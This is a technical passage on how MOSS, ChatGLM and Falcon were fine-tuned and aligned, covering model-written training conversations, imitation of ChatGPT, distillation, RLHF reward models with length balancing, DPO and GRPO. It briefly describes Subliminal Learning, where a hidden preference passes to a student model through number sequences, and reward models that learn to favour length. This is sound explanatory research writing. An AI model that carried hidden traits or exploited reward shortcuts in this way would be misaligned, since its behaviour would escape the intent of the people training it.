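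GLM-5, released in February 2026, has a context length of about 200,000 tokens. For each token, a layer stores one compressed list of numbers from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all the heads in that layer. GLM-5 also reduces the number of comparisons with a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A small component that needs little compute first scores the earlier tokens, and full attention then uses only those with the highest scores.

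In May 2025, Falcon's developers used a different approach in Falcon-H1, whose larger versions accept up to 256K tokens. Each layer combines ordinary attention with a state-space model, which condenses the preceding text into a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. The state-space model needs no more memory after 200,000 tokens than after 200, but it can't look up an exact earlier passage as attention can, so the developers kept some attention heads.

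## Where the fine-tuning conversations came from

Supervised fine-tuning needs example conversations. OpenAI had people write them for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, the MOSS team had a stronger model write nearly all of its examples, and Falcon's developers downloaded public collections. Many public collections of 2023 consisted of text from OpenAI's models, so Falcon's chat versions were also fine-tuned mainly on text from ChatGPT and related models.

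The training works as in pre-training, except that the loss usually counts only the tokens that the assistant should write:

$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for a token in an answer and 0 for a token in the user's message. The model therefore uses the user's messages as context but doesn't learn to write them. It learns to imitate the answers, including their errors and mannerisms, so it matters a great deal who wrote them.

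### MOSS: from 188 prompts to a million conversations

Fudan University could not afford to have people write answers on a large scale, so Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's models instead. They first wrote 188 prompts in English and Chinese, of which 130 were ordinary requests and 58 concerned honesty. The team used "honesty" mainly to mean that the chatbot should know its own name, developer and similar facts about itself.

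The team then used these prompts to generate more, with a method similar to Self-Instruct, in which a model writes new prompts after seeing a few examples. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022. In one request, the model received eight questions for a chatbot, such as what its name is and who created it, and had to add eight more. The new prompts joined the pool of examples for later requests. Small deviations can build up this way, and the team found that the prompts easily drifted away from the originals. For the first 50 rounds, the team therefore drew examples only from the prompts that people had written.

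| Topic | Seed prompts | Final prompts | Chinese share of final prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 130 | 866,799 | 52% |
| Honesty | 58 | 255,465 | 56% |
| Harmlessness | None | 38,873 | None |

The harmlessness prompts are the exception, because people had written them to test Anthropic's models. The prompts totaled 1.16 million, which the paper rounds up to 1.2 million. The model wrote almost 6,000 prompts per seed, and it seems unlikely that the 255,000 it wrote from 58 questions about a chatbot's identity were very different from one another.

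Next, text-davinci-003 turned each prompt into a conversation. The team gave it a description of MOSS, including a birthplace (Shanghai), a birthday (7 February 2023) and a list of things MOSS can't do, such as feel emotions or see. The description also said that replies should be detailed and well organised, usually 50 to 300 words long, and often contain a list of practical suggestions. MOSS should be polite and explain its refusals, while the user should write briefly and often ask deeper follow-up questions. After each reply, the program added a marker that opens the user's turn and had text-davinci-003 continue, so the model wrote both sides of the conversation.

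OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred long answers. In MOSS's case, the developers asked for long answers explicitly.

The program chose the number of turns at random, up to a maximum of ten, from a distribution the paper describes as log-normal with $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$. With the usual meaning of these symbols, about three quarters of the conversations would have reached the maximum. But the published chart only goes up to 350,000 conversations of any one length, so 3 is more likely the intended average number of turns.

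For fine-tuning, the team put a short statement about MOSS's identity before each conversation and cut off everything beyond 2,048 tokens. They trained for two passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 73,000 updates, on one server with eight A100s. The learning rate was $9 \times 10^{-6}$, a little under a third of the peak rate in pre-training. InstructGPT's developers made 16 passes, but over only about 13,000 examples.

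### Real prompts from a public trial

This first version could hold a conversation, but its training covered only topics the developers had thought of. They put it online on 20 February 2023 to find out what people wanted. According to Shanghai Daily, the rush of visitors crashed the server. Sun Tianxiang, a lead developer, told the newspaper that the trial had revealed many problems and that the feedback varied in quality. The model's answers also varied in quality, especially in Chinese, and the team hoped to improve the worst ones in the next version.

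After removing duplicates and very short messages, Sun and colleagues had about 100,000 prompts from real users. They used text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, to sort these by type, and selected about 10,000 as new seeds based on how common and how difficult they were. They then repeated the earlier procedure, using gpt-3.5-turbo to write the conversations because it was better at dialogue. They also split the long description in two, so that one request produced the assistant's replies and another the user's.

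The result was about 1.1 million conversations. Sun and colleagues write that the training data has the same distribution as the real prompts, but their own figures don't support this:

| Type | Real prompts | Training conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 53.1% | – |
| Code | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| Casual chat | 7.4% | – |
| Writing | 7.2% | 32.2% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 5.7% | – |
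| Brainstorming | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Role-playing | 5.0% | 23.2% |
| Language tasks | 2.9% | – |
| Complex instructions | – | 9.0% |
| Harmlessness | – | 7.0% |
| Honesty | – | 0.5% |

More than half of the users' prompts were open questions, which have no category of their own in the training data. The two lists use different categories, so some open questions may have ended up under complex instructions or elsewhere. But role-playing is almost five times as common in the training data as among the users' prompts, and writing is more than four times as common. Selecting seeds partly by difficulty would have changed the mixture in any case.

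The MOSS team has published most of its fine-tuning conversations. The dataset page, *moss-003-sft-data*, lists 1,074,551 of them, including 19,701 in which the user switches languages or asks for the rest of an unfinished reply. The team left out the honesty conversations because they contain private information. None of the other developers compared here released the conversations they produced for their first chatbot, so fine-tuning is easiest to study in MOSS.

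Sun and colleagues compared the new version with the first on 1,200 real prompts kept out of training. The new version won 71.20% of the comparisons, tied 12.12% and lost 16.68%. It also won 68.47% against Chinese Alpaca, a 13-billion-parameter open model, but lost more often than it won against gpt-3.5-turbo, which had generated its training conversations. The researchers describe their evaluations as automatic, which suggests that a model did the judging, but they don't name one.

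The gain over the first version is large, but the team changed both the prompts and the model that wrote the answers, so either change or both could have caused it. A third set of conversations, with the new prompts and answers from text-davinci-003, would have separated the two effects. The test prompts also came from the same website as the new seeds, which favours the new version, although testing on them is reasonable for a chatbot meant to serve that website's users.

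### Training MOSS to use tools

A model of this size was weak at answering open questions. Qiu Xipeng, who led the project, told Shanghai Daily that MOSS made more factual errors than ChatGPT but would become more capable once it could search for information or use external knowledge bases. The team therefore trained a version that could use a search engine, a calculator, an equation solver and an image generator.

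OpenMOSS's download page for *moss-moon-003-sft* shows how the model uses search. A user asks in Chinese who stars in the Korean television series *The Glory*. The model first writes a brief note that it has to look this up, then a search command containing the title and the Chinese word for leading actors. The program stops the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues and names Song Hye-kyo and three other actors, citing the first search result.

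Training requires examples of all these parts. Sun and colleagues analysed the requests they had collected from real users, selected a few hundred that these tools could solve, and used text-davinci-003 to produce more like them. They tried to make these difficult enough to need a tool, since MOSS should answer simple questions by itself. OpenAI's models could not produce usable notes and commands from instructions alone, so the researchers wrote some by hand as examples. A program then ran every command with the real tool. For searches, it took the first three web pages Google returned and shortened them with TextRank, which picks out a text's central sentences, because whole pages would not have fitted into 2,048 tokens. Finally, text-davinci-003 wrote the reply.

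Search results often contain messy text that the model should use but not learn to write, so the team excluded them from the loss ($m_t = 0$ in the formula above). The team also added ordinary conversations in which some tools were available but not needed, so that the model would learn not to use tools unnecessarily.

Published figures for the amount of tool data differ. The paper gives 200,000 conversations for each of the three text tools and 50,000 for the image generator, a total of 650,000. The dataset page gives about 300,000 for the three text tools combined and 50,000 for images. The download page gives about 300,000 in total. Perhaps the team filtered the data before training or release, or the paper's 200,000 should have been the total for more than one tool.

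A list before each conversation states which tools are on or off. To test whether MOSS follows it, the researchers used new requests that called for a particular tool, once with the tool on and once with it off:

| Tool | Called when on | Called when off |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 99.3% | 3.93% |
| Calculator | 89.2% | 28.67% |
| Equation solver | 52.3% | 7.70% |

Calls to a disabled tool do little harm because the program can ignore them. Missed calls are more serious because the model then has to work out the answer without the tool. Sun and colleagues suspect that MOSS missed almost half of the equations because people phrase such problems in so many ways.

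The test measures only whether MOSS called the tool, and a call can still contain the wrong numbers or a poor search term. In a separate test with 1,000 factual questions, 500 calculations and 300 equation problems, the tools improved accuracy considerably, but accuracy did not exceed about 60% in any of the three groups. MOSS sometimes failed to call a tool or passed it the wrong values, and had difficulty combining information from several search results. ChatGLM gained a similar ability to use tools with its third generation in October 2023, six months after the tool-using version of MOSS came out.

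### ChatGLM's human-written examples

The ChatGLM team had people write its fine-tuning examples. Zeng and colleagues report in their paper on the model family that the developers wrote most of the prompts and answers for ChatGLM-6B and the 130-billion-parameter version. For later models, the company combined examples from its own staff with data bought from other firms, and applied strict quality control. The paper does not give the number of examples, their topics or the balance of Chinese and English. The MOSS team, writing a few months before the paper appeared in June 2024, listed ChatGLM's fine-tuning data as "Unknown" in its comparison of open models.

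Developers who write their own examples know what they want, and they can quickly add more when they notice a weakness. But a small group of engineers probably asks about different things than the public does, as the MOSS team found with its own seeds in a trial. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether they collected prompts from users of their chat service for this stage.

The GLM-4 paper reports one general lesson, that authentic human prompts and interactions, rather than templates or model-written answers, were vital to the quality of the result. This seems to contradict the MOSS team's approach, but the paper doesn't compare the two kinds of data experimentally, and the lesson concerns GLM-4, which came after a year of commercial development. A proper test would require fine-tuning the same base model once on human-written answers and once on model-written answers to the same prompts.

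MOSS's second version fits half of the claim, since it improved greatly with real prompts but a model still wrote all the answers. The ChatGLM team has also used some model-written data. Another company's model wrote the long-document tasks in LongAlign.

### Falcon's borrowed conversations

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) put most of its effort into pre-training and fine-tuned Falcon on conversations that others had published. The model cards describe the data briefly:

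| Model | Fine-tuning data | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Baize 65%, GPT4All 25%, GPTeacher 5%, RefinedWeb 5% | 250 million |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Baize, mixed with 5% RefinedWeb | 150 million |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | UltraChat, Platypus and Airoboros, shares not given | Not given |

Baize consists of conversations in which ChatGPT generated both sides. GPT4All contains answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPTeacher contains answers from GPT-4. About 95% of the fine-tuning text therefore came from OpenAI's models, according to the shares in TII's *falcon-7b-instruct* model card. The remaining 5% was web text from pre-training. The card does not explain its purpose, but OpenAI had also mixed pre-training text into InstructGPT's last stage to keep the model from losing abilities. TII's *Falcon-40B-Instruct* card lists the same proportion of web text.

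For the largest model, TII's *Falcon-180B-Chat* lists only UltraChat, Airoboros and Platypus. OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues and most of Airoboros, while Platypus consists mainly of science and logic questions written by people. None of the three Falcon model cards mentions preference data or reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning is the last documented alignment step for Falcon's chat versions.

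Falcon-7B was pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, 6,000 times as many as its fine-tuning data contained. TII presents the instruct versions as ready-to-use examples. It advises anyone building their own chatbot to start from the base models, and recommends adding safeguards before using any of them in a product.

At TII, Almazrouei and colleagues also fine-tuned several versions of Falcon-40B, each on a different dataset. Fifteen annotators gave star ratings to the versions' answers to 250 prompts, without knowing which version had produced which answer. The team also tested the versions on SuperGLUE, the set of language-understanding tasks on which GLM had beaten BERT.

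The version trained on FLAN scored highest on SuperGLUE, but the annotators rated it lowest. FLAN is a large collection of older research datasets that its creators turned into instructions, for example by asking whether one sentence follows from another. Versions trained on Self-Instruct data, the kind that MOSS used, gained less on SuperGLUE, but the annotators rated them much higher.

The most likely reason is that FLAN resembles SuperGLUE. Many of FLAN's correct answers are a single word or a short phrase, which suits a test with fixed answers but disappoints someone who wants advice or a story. The experiment is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its score on older language tests. It doesn't show that the FLAN version had less knowledge, and the researchers publish the ratings only as a chart and don't break them down by type of prompt.

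### Does imitating ChatGPT copy more than its style?

Annotators may prefer an answer because it is correct or merely because it sounds good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in models trained on ChatGPT's answers. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on datasets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The largest dataset combined about 50,000 English ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 examples from public chat channels.

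The results looked excellent at first. Crowd workers compared pairs of answers to 255 new prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the trends were the same, although its ratings favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

However, the broad ChatGPT data did not improve accuracy on tests with known answers, which included MMLU, Python programming problems and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. More data made no difference or made the results worse, while a larger base model improved them steadily. The researchers also tried a narrow dataset for Natural Questions, which they made by giving ChatGPT examples from ten real question-and-answer pairs and having it write 6,000 similar ones.

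| Score on Natural Questions | Base model | After broad ChatGPT data | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The narrow data closed almost two thirds of the gap for the larger model, while the broad data widened it. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating ChatGPT at one task is feasible, but matching it broadly would require an enormous and far more varied dataset.

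The imitation models did acquire ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt matched in this respect 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain a technical point about reinforcement learning with a short introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the imitation model's is entirely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge can easily miss this difference in accuracy.

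The researchers interpret fine-tuning as teaching a model to bring out knowledge it gained in pre-training. On this view, imitating a more knowledgeable model can do harm. If ChatGPT's answer contains a fact the smaller model never learned, the smaller model learns to produce something that looks like a fact. OpenAI had described the same danger with answers written by human trainers.

The two smaller Falcon chat versions used 150 and 250 million tokens, close to the upper end of this experiment, so the finding probably applies to them too. The finding also raises doubts about what Falcon's star ratings measured. MOSS's dataset was larger. If its 1.1 million conversations averaged three replies of 150 words each, which is only a guess, they would contain about 500 million words of answers.

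MOSS is also a possible counterexample to the view that fine-tuning brings out existing knowledge. Sun and colleagues report that fine-tuning clearly raised its scores on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, it even overtook Alpaca, which had a much stronger base model. But MOSS's base model did poorly on both tests, and a model can learn from conversations to understand the question and choose an answer properly without learning any new facts. That explanation would fit the view.

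Gudibande and colleagues mention several limits of their study. Some test questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would have made the gap look larger. They trained the smaller model only on ChatGPT's answers and did not use ChatGPT to judge its answers, whereas the MOSS team later used GPT-4 as a judge. They also collected data with simple methods. Their crowd workers saw no programming or non-English prompts, so the favourable ratings do not cover those.

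Microsoft researchers took up the point about data in June 2023 with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA. They trained it on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, prompting both for step-by-step explanations instead of bare answers. Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Vicuna is a ChatGPT imitation of the same size, trained on ShareGPT conversations. The result supports the idea that a model can learn more than style from richer answers, but it took far more examples than the Berkeley team had used, roughly as that team had predicted.

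### Distillation after 2025

Training a model on a stronger model's output is now usually called distillation, and its results since 2025 are much better than those of 2023, especially in mathematics and programming. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate solutions to many problems. It kept the correct ones, added other examples for a total of about 800,000, and fine-tuned smaller open models on them. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%.

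These student models learned more than a tone of voice. They differed from the imitation models of 2023 in that their base models were far stronger, their examples contained complete reasoning, and DeepSeek could check the solutions. The result contradicts the broad claim that imitation doesn't improve problem solving, but it is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' findings that the base model matters and that targeted imitation works. It provides little evidence about factual knowledge, since a smaller model still can't use reasoning to supply a fact it has never learned.

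A model trained on another model's output can also pick up traits that nobody intended to teach. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before, although the numbers did not mention animals. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, but generally not otherwise. MOSS and Falcon had different base models from OpenAI's, so they would be unlikely to inherit hidden preferences in this way, though they could still copy habits visible in the text.

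Large developers now also train on text from their own earlier models, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Smaller teams have far more public data to choose from than in 2023, including data in Chinese. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) released a set of Chinese datasets for pre-training and fine-tuning, including one of textbook-style text written by a model. They still describe the shortage of high-quality Chinese data as a significant problem.

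## Reinforcement learning from human feedback in ChatGLM

ChatGLM's developers adopted OpenAI's InstructGPT method for learning from human preferences, training a reward model and then applying PPO. They didn't describe this in detail until a year after their first release, and then only for later models.

### What the developers disclosed for each release

On the ChatGLM-6B model card, THUDM lists supervised fine-tuning, "feedback bootstrap" and RLHF as the steps after pre-training, without explaining any of them. "Feedback bootstrap" is not a standard term and could mean anything from collecting users' ratings to having the model produce its own training examples.

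In 2024, Zeng and colleagues wrote that the team had supplemented ChatGLM-6B's pre-training "mostly by SFT", and that they were only starting to examine how to apply RLHF effectively around the time they wrote the fine-tuning examples. The two accounts are compatible if the team tried some RLHF before the release, but that RLHF can't have contributed much. ChatGLM-6B is therefore a poor example of what RLHF does for a small Chinese model.

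The card for *ChatGLM2-6B* mentions only "human preference alignment training". This could mean RLHF, or just more fine-tuning on answers that people judged good.

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of reinforcement learning from human feedback in ChatGLM in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. They trained two models. They call one ChatGLM-6B in the text, which suggests the March 2023 release, but label it ChatGLM3-6B in the results table. The other has 32 billion parameters, and its version number, 2310, suggests October 2023. The developers used the paper's training pipeline for the models behind their chat website and phone apps, but they don't say whether they also used it for the publicly downloadable ChatGLM3-6B.

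Zeng and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning with most of GLM-4's alignment. They used RLHF to address remaining problems, such as rejected requests, answers that mix Chinese and English, and conversations that lose coherence after several turns.

### Choosing prompts and collecting comparisons

A reward model learns little from a comparison of two answers if the prompt is unclear. Hou and colleagues therefore sorted prompts by purpose, made sure each category had enough of them, and used a classifier to check that each prompt had a clear intention, made sense and was something the model could answer. A request for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget under 5,000 passed. The team rejected "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" as incomprehensible and a question about tomorrow's lottery numbers as unanswerable. They also used simple rules to remove prompts that were too short.

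InstructGPT's prompts for reinforcement learning came straight from customers, so they included more of the confused requests that real users make. If ChatGLM's stricter selection leaves no unanswerable questions in the training, the model gets no reward for saying that it can't answer, or for asking what a vague request means. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback.

Annotators saw one prompt with two answers and chose the better one, considering helpfulness and safety. (The MOSS team had a model make such choices.) Grammatical errors and unexpected switches between Chinese and English counted against an answer's helpfulness. The ChatGLM team threw out ties and circular choices, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. According to the paper's introduction, the fine-tuned model wrote both answers, but according to the section on data collection, various chat models did. Answers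 from several models would give the reward model a wider range of quality to learn from.

ChatGLM's dataset contained 221,866 comparisons, with answers averaging 268 tokens and dialogues averaging 2.4 turns. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which amounts to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. ChatGLM's dataset is near the lower end of that range, but its separate comparisons probably carry more information per pair, because many pairs within a ranking can be inferred from the others. For example, ranking four answers produces six pairs, three of which follow from the other three.

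### Keeping length and large scores out of the reward model

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned ChatGLM and is trained with the same pairwise loss as InstructGPT's reward model. Because people tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, the reward model can learn to reward length itself.

Hou and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from the data. They grouped the answer pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each bucket, they balanced the number of pairs that the longer answer won against the number it lost. Suppose a bucket holds 10,000 pairs with differences of 100 to 150 tokens, and the longer answer won 6,500 of them. A reward model that always preferred the longer answer would be right 65% of the time. Dropping 3,000 of the pairs that the longer answer won leaves 3,500 of each kind, so the same model would be right only 50%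 of the time.

Narrow buckets work better because, within a wide one, the longer answers may still win mostly in pairs where the length difference is large. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers everything the user asked, and balanced data will understate this advantage. InstructGPT's training did not include this balancing step. ChatGLM-RLHF reports no comparison with a reward model trained on unbalanced data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

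The developers also noticed that the reward model's scores fluctuated strongly during training. The pairwise loss doesn't fix their absolute level, so the team added a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = s_{\text{better}}^2 + s_{\text{worse}}^2$$

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 have the same pairwise loss as scores of 101.5 and 100.5, but the penalty is 2.5 for the first pair and about 20,400 for the second. It falls to 0.5 for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the penalty pulls the scores towards zero. It also discourages large differences between them. If the penalty had the same weight as the pairwise loss, the best possible scores for a single pair would be about 0.2 and −0.2, which corresponds to only 60% confidence in the better answer. The paper doesn't give the weight, which was probably smaller. OpenAI added no such penalty for InstructGPT and only shifted the scores afterwards.

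### Reinforcement learning with a reference answer

Before running PPO, the team had the model write several answers to each prompt and dropped prompts whose answers all got similar scores. When the answers are all about equally good, the model has nothing to learn from the differences between them.

Scores also varied widely from task to task. The reward model might give most poems high scores and most solutions to equations low ones, whatever their quality. PPO has some protection against this. It trains a second network, the critic or value model, to predict the reward, and it strengthens an answer only as far as the reward exceeds the prediction. But the critic's predictions are unreliable early in training. Hou and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model write a reference answer to each prompt in advance and subtracted that answer's score:

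$$r = (s - s_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

The last term is the KL penalty that OpenAI also used. The following scores are invented:

| Prompt | New answer | Reference answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday poem | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Solve an equation | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |

The solution is a clear improvement on the model's earlier attempt, while the poem, despite its much higher raw score, is only slightly better than one the model could already write. After the subtraction, the solution's reward is 1.0, five times the poem's. If the model has also drifted so far that the logarithm for the solution is 20, a $\beta$ of 0.02, as in InstructGPT, would reduce that reward to 0.6.

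The subtraction doesn't change which answer to a prompt is best, because $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for all of them. On average, it doesn't even change the direction of training:

$$\sum_y p(y)\, s_{\text{ref}}\, \nabla \ln p(y) = s_{\text{ref}}\, \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$, and $\nabla$ is the gradient. The sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The benefit is therefore steadier individual updates. OpenAI shifted the scale by the same constant for all prompts, which can't correct for differences between tasks.

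Hou and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model with and without the subtraction. The reward rose similarly in both runs, but with the subtraction it began near zero, which they say made training more stable. They also write that the model drifted less from its starting point without the subtraction, "as expected". A step meant to stabilize training would be expected to reduce drift, so they may have confused the two runs. They don't compare the quality of the two finished models.

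### A forgotten name and broken JSON

After reinforcement learning, the model had lost some habits from fine-tuning. When asked who it was, it answered "an AI assistant" instead of "ChatGLM". It also produced invalid JSON, which matters to businesses that feed the model's output into other programs. A missing bracket makes a JSON file unreadable, but an annotator who judges overall quality may not notice it, and a reward model trained on those judgements won't reliably penalize it. The KL penalty does little to prevent such errors, because a single wrong bracket barely changes the probability of a long answer.

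To counter this, the team continued supervised fine-tuning during PPO on a small set of human-written answers for such tasks. OpenAI had similarly mixed in pre-training text to offset InstructGPT's losses on standard tests. Both teams added the kind of data that had originally taught the model the abilities it was losing. Hou and colleagues don't report how often the model got its name or the JSON wrong before and after the change.

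PPO also took a lot of compute. For the larger model, it ran for two to three days on 8 or 16 servers, each with eight A100s. Generating the answers took more than 80% of that time, because the model has to produce them one token at a time. At its theoretical peak, the hardware could do between 40 and 120 petaflop/s-days of work over the whole run, although actual use is well below the peak. OpenAI's figure for the reinforcement learning of the largest InstructGPT was 60 petaflop/s-days.

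### DPO, which needs no answers during training

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2023, avoids this expense. It rests on the fact that the goal of maximising a reward minus a KL penalty has a known best solution:

$$p_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{old}}\, e^{s/\beta}$$

The best model takes the fine-tuned model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers, while $Z$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives $s = \beta \ln(p_{\text{best}}/p_{\text{old}}) + \beta \ln Z$. When this expression replaces the scores in the reward model's pairwise loss, $Z$ cancels out because it is the same for both answers. What remains is a loss that trains the chatbot directly:

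$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}^{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{old}}^{\text{better}}} - \beta \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}^{\text{worse}}}{p_{\text{old}}^{\text{worse}}}\right)$$

At the start, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the logarithm of the better answer's probability by 5 and lowered that of the worse answer by 5, the expression in brackets is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Training needs no critic and no newly written answers, so it runs much like supervised fine-tuning.

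In its original form, DPO doesn't need a reward model, but Hou and colleagues kept theirs and used it to pick pairs of answers with clearly different scores. This let them make new training pairs without asking annotators again, though any bias in the reward model carries over to the pairs. DPO also keeps using answers generated before training began, which become less typical of the model as it changes, whereas in PPO the reward model always scores newly generated answers.

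### Results on AlignBench

AlignBench, a test by the same group of developers, has 683 open-ended Chinese questions in eight categories. A judge model, here GPT-4, receives each question with the tested model's answer, a reference answer and the criteria for that kind of task, then writes an analysis and gives a score from 1 to 10. Hou and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token, which avoids random variation between runs.

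| Category | 6B, SFT | 6B, DPO | 6B, PPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | 32B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 4.80 | 5.64 | 5.93 | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Advanced Chinese | 5.17 | 4.60 | 5.08 | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 |
| Basic language tasks | 5.21 | 4.94 | 5.28 | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 |
| Mathematics | 2.71 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Writing | 6.72 | 6.85 | 7.13 | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
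| Open questions | 6.55 | 7.29 | 6.84 | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
| Role-playing | 6.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| Logic | 4.02 | 3.81 | 3.90 | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |
| Overall | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

The overall score is not a plain average. The numbers fit a formula in which mathematics and logic together count for half.

PPO and DPO both improved both models, but PPO's lead over DPO is too small to be good evidence that it works better. If scores for single questions vary by about two points, which is a guess, a difference of 0.07 or 0.10 between two models could easily be due to chance. The larger model's gain of 0.38 from SFT to PPO is much less likely to be due to chance. Because PPO needs far more computing, these results support DPO more strongly than the paper suggests.

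Hou and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that their reward model suits creative tasks and is weaker at mathematics and logic. In the larger model, PPO left the mathematics score unchanged but raised the logic score by 0.60, more than it raised the writing score. In the smaller model, professional knowledge and mathematics improved most, while role-playing got slightly worse.

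A model judge may also favour long answers, so the developers measured how long the answers were:

| Tokens per answer | 6B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 255.3 | 305.6 |
| DPO | 427.5 | 410.9 |
| PPO | 237.4 | 379.6 |

In the larger model, DPO made answers 34% longer and PPO 24% longer, despite the length balancing. The paper itself gives 32.6% and 22.9%, which would fit a starting length of about 309 tokens, so one number may have been corrected without updating the others. It also says that DPO and PPO always led to longer answers than SFT, but PPO made the smaller model's answers 7% shorter.

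The smaller model scored 0.32 points higher with fewer words, which is the best evidence in the paper that the improvement is real. Some of the larger model's gain may reflect a scoring preference for longer answers, as Hou and colleagues concede for creative writing.

### Results with human judges

The team also asked people to compare the larger model before and after PPO on 400 Chinese instructions, 50 from each of eight areas. Two annotators judged each pair and could easily declare a tie. The PPO version won 30% of the comparisons, the SFT version won 15%, and 55% were ties. The "15% more wins" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points.

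PPO's advantage was largest in creative writing, where it won 40% of comparisons and lost 8%. It was smallest in mathematics, where it won 16% and lost 14%, or eight wins and seven losses on 50 questions. In programming, PPO won 22% and lost 6%, but most of those questions asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up software on Linux, so the result is not evidence that the model writes better code. The paper describes all the instructions as Chinese, so the questions in the area called "Multilingual" may have been Chinese requests for translations.

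Labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT version about 73% of the time. For ChatGLM, the figure is about 57% if each tie counts as half a win, and 67% if ties are excluded. A closer comparison is impossible because the two teams used different rules for ties, different prompts and different starting models.

The reward model used in this training was often wrong. The 32-billion-parameter version matched carefully checked human choices on 65% of test pairs and the 6-billion-parameter version on 59%, where guessing would give 50%. InstructGPT's reward model reached almost 70% in predicting the choices of labellers whose data it wasn't trained on, and the labellers who supplied its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Hou and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, so it is unclear how much of the larger version's 35% error rate comes from disagreement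 between people.

A weak reward model can still be useful because training averages over many answers. Random errors largely cancel out, but systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers, add up. Increasing the reward model's size more than fivefold raised its accuracy by only six points, which suggests that an even larger model would not have solved the problem.

### Rewards that a program can check

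The newer GLM models spend much of their reinforcement learning on tasks with a right answer. In mathematics, a program or a judge model can compare the result with the known solution, and in programming it can run tests. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how the team does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek that needs no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and in the standard version each attempt counts by how far its reward $R_i$ is above or below the group's average:

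$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The average serves as a baseline, as the reference answer does in ChatGLM.

If all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The GLM-4.5 team therefore changed the problems as the model improved. In a second stage, the team used problems that the model failed in all 8 attempts but could solve at least once in 512. In an experiment with a smaller model, accuracy kept rising with these problems but levelled off without them.

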